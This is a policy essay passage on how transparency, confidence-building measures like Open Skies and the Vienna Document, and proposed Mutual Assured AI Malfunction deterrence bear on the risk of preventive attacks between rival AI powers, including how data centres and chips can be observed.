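A project that is far ahead may frighten its rivals more by proving its lead than by leaving them with rumours. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a wide and public lead can make everyone safer, but the laggard in that model cannot attack. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a laggard loses one of its main reasons not to attack when it sees that it can't catch up.

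*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, found that an attack is most likely when leaders believe artificial general intelligence (AGI) will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy, because informing leaders about powerful AI could persuade them of these things (Clark, 2025). He still thinks most people would initially consider it crazy to keep leaders uninformed.

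The study put the overall probability of war low, but found an attack more likely to come from a state trying to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a rival's. If so, the leader may be the more likely attacker, and its own disclosures would do little to reduce that danger. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* advised American policymakers to rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. Revealing a breakthrough might therefore be riskier for China than for an American company.

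A government might also distrust its own information too much to act on it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* expresses doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If so, rumours alone are unlikely to cause an attack, but a credible announcement might make a rival certain enough to launch one.

The danger is smaller if AI would not give anyone a decisive advantage. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear forces with any confidence, since the enemy can hide, move and duplicate them and the attacker can't rehearse. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that policymakers who accept such limits would have less reason for secrecy or preventive attack. A leader could therefore try to reassure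 its rivals with evidence of what its systems can't do, but that evidence soon goes out of date when the systems are improving fast.

Rivals may also care less about the leader's strength than about its plans. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state shares its interests. If the declining state responds with limited containment, a hostile rising state gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In that model, a rational state starts a preventive war only when it knows that the other's goals are incompatible with its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also think preventive war is most plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

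Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell what AGI could do for its military and coercive power. He doubts that the American government could control the message, because AI companies seeking investors have strong reasons to make large claims.

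## Open Skies and military confidence-building measures

Rival governments can agree in advance on what each will show the other. When the purpose is to show that neither is preparing an attack, the agreement is called a confidence-building measure. European armies have worked under such measures since 1975. The United States proposed a more ambitious one in 1955, but the Soviet Union refused it.

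### The offer of 1955

President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955), he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and let each other's planes photograph them. He admitted that nobody had found a way to verify that a country had eliminated its nuclear weapons. The photographs were meant only to make it hard to prepare a surprise attack unseen. That October, he wrote to the Soviet premier in his *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin* (1955) that the plan was no cure-all but could dispel much of the fear and suspicion. He also offered to accept a Soviet proposal to station inspectors at key points in both countries.

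Khrushchev rejected the plan at the buffet the same evening. According to Bohlen's (1955) *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, he objected that the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information each side's spies already had, while leaving all the weapons in place. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower was arguing for the plan, but his remark also helps to explain the refusal, because photographs that show no attack is being prepared also show bomber crews where to aim.

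Khrushchev's son Sergei gives a further reason for the Soviet refusal in *The Day We Shot Down the U-2*. He recalls that the Americans took it as a sign that the Soviet Union was hiding something very dangerous, when it had no such thing to hide. His father feared that the West might be tempted to strike if it learned how weak the Soviet Union was. This is a son's recollection, written long afterwards, but Kaysen's 1961 plan for a surprise attack suggests that the fear was reasonable.

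The exchange would also have been unequal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors* (1956) pointed out that anyone could photograph 99% of American territory by hiring a private plane, while American pictures of the Soviet Union were patchy. In return, the Soviet government wanted a limit of 1.5 million troops on each side. The United States had proposed a similar limit in 1952, when it was confident the Soviets would refuse, but now backed away because the cut would have gutted its overseas bases. According to *President Eisenhower presents his "Open Skies" plan* (2009), Eisenhower later said he had expected the Soviets to refuse the flights too.

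The United States soon photographed the Soviet Union despite the refusal. According to *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, the CIA pushed the U-2 forward rapidly after Geneva, and the flights began about a year later. The Soviet Union therefore lost much of its secrecy without gaining an aerial view of the United States. The refusal also hurt Eisenhower, who could have published pictures from agreed flights much more easily than U-2 pictures during the missile gap controversy.

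### Enough to verify, but not enough to endanger

Khrushchev's refusal is an example of a wider problem, the transparency-security trade-off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because the inspectors would learn too much. They use this to explain why states spend so much on arms when they could agree to stay level and save the money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they wanted.

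In their model, one state may build a new weapon while another watches. A deal to stop the weapon has to meet two requirements:

- **Transparency:** the watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security:** the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

Suppose peace gives the two states a combined 10 a year, and each year counts for 10% less than the one before, so that peace is worth 100 in total. If they fought now, the watcher could expect 50 and the other state 40. If the other state had the new weapon when they fought, it could expect 80. A secret programme costs 1 a year and has a 20% chance of success each year. Without a deal, the watcher does slightly better by attacking at once than by waiting. The paper's formulas imply that a deal can prevent the war if the watcher has at least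 a 61% chance each year of catching a programme.

Now suppose spies would catch a programme 30% of the time and inspectors would catch it 70% of the time. If the inspectors learn nothing else useful, both states gain from a deal. If what they learn shifts 2 points of the expected result of a war from the inspected state to the watcher, a deal is still possible, but only if the chance of detection is at least 66%. If it shifts 6 points, no deal is possible, because the watcher is too tempted to attack and the inspected state is too tempted to expel the inspectors and build. Satisfying both states would take 102.6 points, and they have only 100 to share.

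The severity of the trade-off depends partly on what states want to limit. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Only inspectors could have verified such limits, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft factories into military ones. Britain resisted because inspection would expose its shortage of war supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

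Whether a state accepts inspections also depends on what other secrets inspectors could learn. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly to protect Saddam Hussein's life. The office that had hidden his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard, inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. They reject the theory that he was bluffing Iran, citing research that found no evidence for it.

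Better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors be allowed to visit any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept this itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower checks. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to think that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing but not dangerous to reveal.

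A researcher who already knows that talks failed may be inclined to call the trade-off severe, so these cases support the theory less strongly than a prediction would. But officials often mentioned the problem in their records. In a 1951 report, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would also reveal more American secrets.

### Notices, observers and inspectors

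From 1975, European states adopted measures much narrower than what Eisenhower had proposed. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact regularly moved large forces for exercises, and an exercise could hide the start of an invasion. The states therefore agreed to announce large exercises in advance, and later to let foreign officers watch and check them.

| Agreement | Advance notice required | Observers must be invited | Inspections a state must accept |
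| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Over 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | Never | None |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | 17,000 troops | Three a year |
| Vienna Document, current version | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, 42 days ahead | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Three a year, plus visits to check data |

The Helsinki measure was voluntary, and for the Soviet Union it covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers. At Stockholm, the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own territory. The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added a yearly exchange of figures on units, troops and major weapons. Under the emergency procedure described in Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state worried by a neighbour's military activity can ask for an explanation, then for a meeting with the neighbour, and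 finally for a meeting of all the members.

Rules that require governments to announce military exercises involve only a mild trade-off between reassuring rivals and helping them advance. If a government announces that 9,000 soldiers will train near a border in May, its neighbours learn that any large force they see there in March is not part of that exercise, but they learn nothing about how to build its tanks.

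The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 revived Eisenhower's idea in a more limited form. NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact agreed to accept unarmed observation flights over their whole territory at 72 hours' notice. Each country had a yearly quota, with 42 flights for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. The treaty limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, fine enough to tell a tank from a lorry but too coarse to reveal much about how the tank was built. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that the observed country could inspect the plane for unapproved sensors before take-off, or supply its own. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, which mattered most to small countries without spy satellites. The treaty took effect in 2002, and members had flown more than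 1,500 missions by 2020.

### Whether they reduced fear

The timing makes the effect of these measures hard to judge. The Stockholm talks began in 1984 and made little progress until after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and his government accepted inspections only in late summer 1986. The first Vienna Document came a year after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and the Open Skies Treaty was signed three months after the end of the Soviet Union. Better relations clearly helped produce the measures, so the measures may have contributed little to the calm that followed.

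Political change at home could have caused both the agreements and the calm. In her book on arms control, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a leadership change or social unrest can make agreements possible, as states that expect to be deceived take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. But friendly relations are not strictly necessary, since states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

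In 2010 the OSCE, the 57-member organisation that runs the Vienna Document, called the document and a related treaty limiting tanks, artillery and aircraft an anchor of stability in the early 1990s. It doubted that the major powers would have worked together during the wars in Yugoslavia without them. The OSCE is not a neutral judge, and Russia was then too weak to compete much with or without them. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states used the treaty's rules to divide its weapons among themselves, which is better evidence that the measures were useful.

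The old rules also became less useful as armies shrank. The OSCE acknowledged that the dangerous deployments before the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia were too small to require observers. States also tended to use up each country's three inspections early in the year.

### The two withdrawals from Open Skies

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. It accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, barring them along part of the Georgian border and refusing one over a large military exercise in 2019. The United States also needed the flights less than its allies did, because its own satellites provided better pictures.

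Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States. It did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021. Sharing the pictures had made the treaty valuable to small countries, but once the United States had left, sharing could also let it see Russia from the air without opening its own territory in return.

### The Vienna procedures in February 2022

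On 11 February 2022, with Russian forces massed near its borders, Ukraine used the Vienna Document's emergency procedure to demand an explanation. Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum* reported that Russia had 48 hours to reply. Russia circulated a letter a few hours after the deadline. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne, Ukraine refused to count the letter as a reply, partly because it had no real content. Interfax's *Russia refused to attend OSCE Ukraine meeting* reported that Russia's foreign ministry denied any "extraordinary" activity near the border. A Russian delegate told TASS that the movements were planned training that required no notice, and called the concern a "mass psychosis".

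Representatives of 44 countries attended consultations on 16 February, and a second meeting followed two days later. Russia attended neither. According to the record of the second meeting, the OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated that between 126,500 and 150,000 Russian troops were close to its border or in Crimea. Even the lower figure is 14 times the number that requires notice for a single exercise. Russia invaded on 24 February.

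The procedure could not reassure Ukraine, because Russia was preparing to attack. Russia's silence still gave some warning, since a government with a harmless explanation would probably have offered it. Canada's delegation asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true. But other governments could already see the troops in satellite pictures, and the silence added only a little evidence about Russia's intentions.

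An answer could mislead more than silence. In February 2022, the Baltic states used the same procedure to ask Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia. Lithuania's statement, published by the OSCE (2022), welcomed Belarus's willingness to talk, but Russian troops attacked Ukraine from Belarus later that month.

Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that a state caught breaking a deal loses something it values. By February 2022, Russia apparently cared little about what it would lose by ignoring the Vienna Document. Canada complained that Russia had kept using its right to inspect other countries while obstructing inspections of itself. The yearly exchange of figures continued after the invasion of Ukraine, so a confidence-building measure can survive without preventing a war between its participants.

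### Which facts about AI resemble troop movements

A confidence-building measure for AI would need to disclose facts that reassure a rival without helping it catch up or attack. Four kinds of information might qualify.

| Information | What it could show | What it could give away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total computing capacity | There is no large hidden build-up | Who is ahead, and where the data centres are |
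| Notice of a large training run | No surprise is coming from that run | When to expect a stronger model |
| Results of agreed tests | The model lacks an ability that the rival fears | The model has that ability |
| Incident reports | A break-in was an accident | Weaknesses in the developer's controls |

Computing capacity is the part of an AI project most like a battleship, because large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. A rival can therefore roughly check a declared total from outside. The total reveals nothing about algorithms, but it indicates a project's position in the race, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model such information makes close and decisive races more dangerous. Disclosing exact locations could also help an attacker choose targets, but a rounded national total would avoid most of that risk.

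Developers might announce training runs the way states announce military exercises, giving the dates and general purpose of any run that uses more than a set amount of computing. The threshold could go out of date, as the Vienna Document's did. A developer with unusually efficient private techniques could stay well below the threshold and still train a model as capable as those the rule was meant to cover.

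An AI model also differs from an army on exercise because it remains after training ends. Its owner can copy it and may be able to use it in a cyberattack without visible preparation, whereas soldiers go home after an exercise and have to mass near a border again before they can invade. Coe and Vaynman similarly expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, because a cyber weapon is not a large object that looks different from civilian goods. A notice would therefore be most useful before training begins.

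Test results are the hardest to share safely. A reassuring result covers only the model that the developer chose to test, while an alarming one reveals a capability and may lead a rival to speed up. Bucknall and colleagues warn that cooperating on the tests themselves could also leak security information when they cover chemical, biological and nuclear abilities. One possible answer is to design a test like the sensor at the missile factory, so that it reports only whether a model has passed an agreed threshold.

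Incident reports seem the most promising place to start. If an AI system breaks into another country's computers by mistake, its developer's government has a strong reason to explain quickly, before the other side treats the break-in as an attack. The government can describe what happened and how the developer stopped it without explaining how to build the model. But a government that ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the other side would need evidence, such as records of what the system did.

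### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research the United States and China could share without too much risk. They worried that joint work might advance dangerous capabilities in general, help one side more than the other, expose secrets or let a partner plant a flaw in shared systems. They judged that work on verification methods and common protocols might be suitable, though they did not try to measure the benefits. One of their precedents is the American decision in the early 1960s to share with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The design was simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

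Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, has proposed "structured transparency", in which rivals verify agreed limits on weapons without exposing sensitive details. His essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* suggests technical tests that could confirm compliance without revealing how a system works. He expects the necessary tools to arrive only after AI has made provably secure software practical, which limits what his proposal can do until then, but he thinks rivals can start work on verification protocols now.

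Drexler also argues that uncertainty about who would win an AI race makes cooperation more attractive, and that a state might take extreme steps, even nuclear ones, if it became convinced it was losing. On this view, confidence-building measures are safer if they reveal that the two sides are roughly level or that neither is preparing an attack.

*AI and International Security*, a February 2026 paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), called for AI laboratories to give national security planners better information and compared this with the technical advice nuclear scientists gave during the Cold War. Planners most need to know when AI will speed up military research, how much computing important capabilities require and how fast costs will fall. These facts could help governments avoid exaggerated fears, but a rival could also use the computing figures to work out how much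 it had to spend to catch up. Such information is better suited to private briefings than to exchanges with a rival, although briefing one government does little to calm another.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing rounded figures and keeping the exact ones confidential, which deals with this problem by giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Their plan is for domestic regulation, but two governments could exchange rounded figures in the same way.

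The exact figures would need a monitor that both governments trusted. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by reporting only whether each side was complying. METR's inspections in early 2026 come closest to this for AI, but METR is an American organisation. Chinese officials would have reason to fear that American spies could use such a monitor as they used the inspectors in Iraq, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese spies.

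## Whether rival AI projects can be observed well enough for deterrence

Confidence-building measures require governments to agree to some disclosure, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a plan for rivals that have not yet agreed on anything. Each state would watch the other's AI projects by whatever means it has, and threaten to sabotage any project that seemed about to give its owner lasting dominance. The threat works only if each state can tell which projects those are.

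### How MAIM is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because its sole owner might be able to defeat even a nuclear-armed enemy. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side refrains from a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds instead of retaliating afterward.

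To deter a rival's AI project, a state has to track the rival's computing power, chips and data centres, and what its AI scientists are working on. It also has to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that it doesn't attack a data centre that only runs consumer services. The main example of a destabilising project is an "intelligence recursion", in which perhaps thousands of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack as critical capabilities.

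A state that detected such a project would respond in steps. It could start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A state that could sabotage a rival's AI project has leverage to demand transparency through inspections. If it obtained them, it would not have to rely on spies alone when deciding whether to sabotage the project.

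### Arnold's objection

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold offered four arguments that the United States and China could not watch each other's AI projects well enough for deterrence to work.

Chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because a developer can also get ahead with a better algorithm, a new model design or a way of learning more from less data, none of which requires new facilities. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them. But DeepSeek had published its main reinforcement learning method almost a year earlier, so the surprise may have been due more to American inattention than to Chinese secrecy.

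Progress may also be so fast that a laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it before its rivals understood what had happened. A government that feared this would have to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking on poor evidence. Since each side knows that the other faces this choice, each has a reason to strike first.

Observation is also difficult because there are many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some of them at several sites. Arnold thinks China can observe American projects more easily than the United States can observe Chinese ones, because American laboratories have poor security, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can monitor people much more freely. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted verification will help once AI development needs less centralised computing. Arnold objects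 that the tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

Spying can itself cause a crisis. A spy with enough access to judge a project's progress can also steal from it, so the other side can't tell monitoring from theft. Arnold also expects governments to spread false information that understates their progress, since rivals are less likely to sabotage a project that seems to be behind.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's centre, accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They say that in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence. On the number of sites, they point out that the leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and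 hot to put underground easily. They add that intelligence services would spy on AI projects anyway.

This is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that states could observe rival AI projects well enough for the threat to deter them.

### Where to draw the line

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) checked the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI thinks governments should prevent the development of superintelligence, so he was not objecting to the proposal's aim. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that triggers sabotage. A rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor whether the rival crosses it, and both must understand where the line is.

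Abecassis thinks a recursion is a poor red line because it comes so late. It might take only days or weeks, and a company that already uses AI to write software autonomously is close to one. But an earlier line drawn at dangerous abilities would also cover ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. A rival could also approach the line in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack.

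Abecassis found the argument for inspections circular. A state is supposed to win access by threatening to sabotage a project that crosses the line, but without access it can't tell whether the project has crossed it. The state could threaten other targets to get access, but he knows of no precedent for this, and states have good reason to resist blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise line fixed in advance. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits in talks or, if talks failed, use early, mild sabotage to show a rival that it had gone too far. If a recursion turned out to be too late a point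 to draw the line, better transparency would help states enforce an earlier one.

The comparison with the power grid is weak. A vague threat can work when the forbidden act is obvious once it happens, as a national blackout would be, but a foreign government might not notice that AI systems had taken over a laboratory's research. Falling back to an earlier line also assumes that states already have the inspections Abecassis thinks they can't get. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer to him is that deterrence can begin with each state's own spies and satellites and lead to agreed verification later.

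Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see, but enforcing limits on them would also delay many harmless uses of AI.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear red line, visible attacks and retaliation that is almost certain to succeed. They found none of the seven clearly present in MAIM. A state might hide its data centres or spread its training across many sites. Even if the state worked in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous its AI was.

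They also doubted that governments would act on what they saw. Training an AI model is normal and legal, unlike firing missiles at a data centre. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, so Chinese leaders might not have believed they were about to face domination. Sabotage might fail, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. Fear of a much more forceful response might also deter a state from attempting it.

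Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they come to understand this, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They think sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because it could push the rival towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research.

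Wildeford and Delaney had also complained that states would find it hard to identify an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back regardless of who might be responsible. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with their idea that mild sabotage would serve as a warning, because a developer can't learn where China's red line is from a fault it attributes to Russia or to bad luck.

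The American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons also appears in both arguments. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 version of it as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American project. If the threat works as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it may protect American data centres along with the power grid.

### Buildings and electricity

In 2026 outsiders can learn a good deal about where AI computing takes place. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres in satellite pictures by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They estimate a site's power use from the type, number and size of its cooling units, and expect about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. By 3 December 2026 their database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the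 true share could be between 30% and 79%. Intelligence agencies, with better satellites and secret sources, can presumably find more.

Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites by size, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Visible cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
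| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Small air-conditioning units | About 43% of American commercial buildings |

In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite pictures found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Electricity records have a similar limit, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw steady power all day, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much as the smallest site in the table.

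These comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state secretly building a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Such a site might not need the public grid. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which is on the scale of what the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce.

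Observing a data centre from outside can show that it is operating but leave its chips and computing power uncertain. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. Researchers could tell that it was operating from the blur of turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. They estimated that it had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% as much as the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But they inferred that it used Huawei's Ascend chips, and they assumed that 76% of the racks were occupied because that was the reported figure for the surrounding district. By the same method, the estimate would be about 107,000 H100-equivalents if all the racks were occupied and about 53,000 if half were. If the building held smuggled H100s instead, its estimated 170 megawatts could run about 130,000 of them.

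Observers may also not know who uses a data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, which it describes as only "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Irene Zhang concluded that computing power is hard to infer from satellite data, because outsiders don't know which chips a Chinese data centre contains or how heavily it uses them.

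*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, is more optimistic. It found discrepancies between companies' announcements and the construction visible from space, so satellites can catch at least some false or outdated claims about buildings. For MAIM, though, the main difficulty is that the red line concerns what the chips are doing, and a data centre full of AI systems designing their successors may look the same from above as one answering customers' questions.

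### Chips, people, models and spies

Counting chips gives a rough estimate of a country's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet. The total was about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing Chinese models need, was nearly the same.

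The most uncertain parts of the count are also the easiest to hide. About a million of the chips were rented, many of them in Southeast Asia, and satellite images of China would not show them. An estimated 450,000 were smuggled, but the true number could be under 200,000 or above 1.3 million. News of one smuggling plot raised the estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Koopmanschap and Barten think there may be about a million AI chips worldwide whose owners researchers can't identify.

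People may be harder to hide than machines. Zhang notes that China's few star AI researchers know one another and that many have worked abroad. If several of them stopped publishing and left their companies at once, foreign colleagues would probably notice, as Flerov did when American physicists stopped publishing on uranium. But a company could start an intelligence recursion with the staff it already has.

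Published models are better evidence of ability, because anyone can test them. Many Chinese companies release their models' weights, which makes China more transparent in this respect than the United States. However, a published model shows only the minimum its developer can do. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which would remove some of this evidence.

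Only a source inside a project can reveal unreleased test results, plans and the division of work between people and AI. Scher and Thiergart include spies, whistleblowers, careless leaks and formal interviews among such sources. MAIM depends most on this information, which is also the hardest to check. In 1941, for example, Beria had an accurate report on the atomic bomb but suspected that the British had planted it.

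Outside observation can therefore support a limit on very large data centres, provided nobody makes a great effort to hide one, but a ban on automated AI research would also require help from spies or from the developers themselves.

### Attacking a harmless project or missing a dangerous one

A state that relies on such evidence can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistakes this for a superintelligence project, and attacks. In his example of a missed danger, American spies overlook a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

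An intelligence service that reduces its false alarms will usually miss more dangerous AI projects, and vice versa. Suppose one of 20 large projects is dangerous, and the service flags 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. On average it flags 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones, so a flagged project has only a 32% chance of being dangerous. A stricter standard that flags 60% of dangerous projects and 2% of harmless ones raises that chance to 61%, but the service then misses a dangerous project 40% of the time.

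Voluntary disclosure mainly helps by reducing false alarms. If ten of the harmless projects prove that they are harmless, the original standard produces only 0.9 false alarms on average, and a flagged project has an even chance of being dangerous. The service can also concentrate its spies on the ten remaining projects.

The owner of the dangerous project has no reason to volunteer the truth, so disclosure does little directly to help rivals detect the danger, and it can even make them more likely to miss it. If the project has a 30% chance of passing as harmless, perhaps by showing inspectors only some of its work, the chance of missing it rises from 10% to 37%. Careless disclosure can also cause false alarms. A company that advertises a high programming score may only want to attract customers, but a rival could take the score as a sign that a recursion is near.

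Missed violations and false alarms both weaken deterrence. Suppose a state gains 50 by keeping to the limits, 100 by reaching superintelligence first and nothing if a rival successfully sabotages its project. If sabotage works 80% of the time, the state will keep to the limits if it expects more than a 62.5% chance of detection. If the rival also attacks a quarter of harmless projects by mistake, keeping to the limits is worth only 40, and the chance of detection has to be above 75%. If sabotage works only half the time, even certain detection isn't enough, because breaking the limits is still worth 50, at least as much as keeping to them.

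That last case may be the realistic one. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Such games are weak evidence about real governments, but if governments would act the same way, more transparency would not make MAIM work.

### Whether disclosure shows a rival where and when to strike

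The information that makes deterrence work could also help an attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja partly intend this, since they want projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". A state that keeps to the limits has little to fear from visibility if its rival attacks only projects that break them. But the players in those exercises routinely sabotaged each other. If governments would do the same to win the race, disclosure would just make a project easier to attack, even if it kept to the limits.

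How much a disclosure helps an attacker depends on what it contains. The location of a very large data centre is rarely secret, so confirming it gives away little. Details of a site's defences, or of where a developer keeps spare copies of its models, would be much more useful. A rival doesn't need those details to judge whether the developer is keeping to the limits. An inspector who lives on site could report on compliance and keep the rest confidential.

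For deterrence to work, a rival needs to know when a project is about to cross the line, but that news is also the signal to attack. One example is the share of inference going to internal models, which Charnock and colleagues want developers to report. Regular reports from an early stage would reduce the danger. A rival that saw the share rise from 10% to 20% and then 30% would have time to protest and negotiate. If it first learned of the share at 90%, it might think that only force could still work.

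A leader could also reject MAIM altogether. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States threatens massive retaliation for sabotage, protects its projects and makes it hard for China to judge their progress. They admit this is risky. Hendrycks and Khoja think such secrecy would invite panic, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

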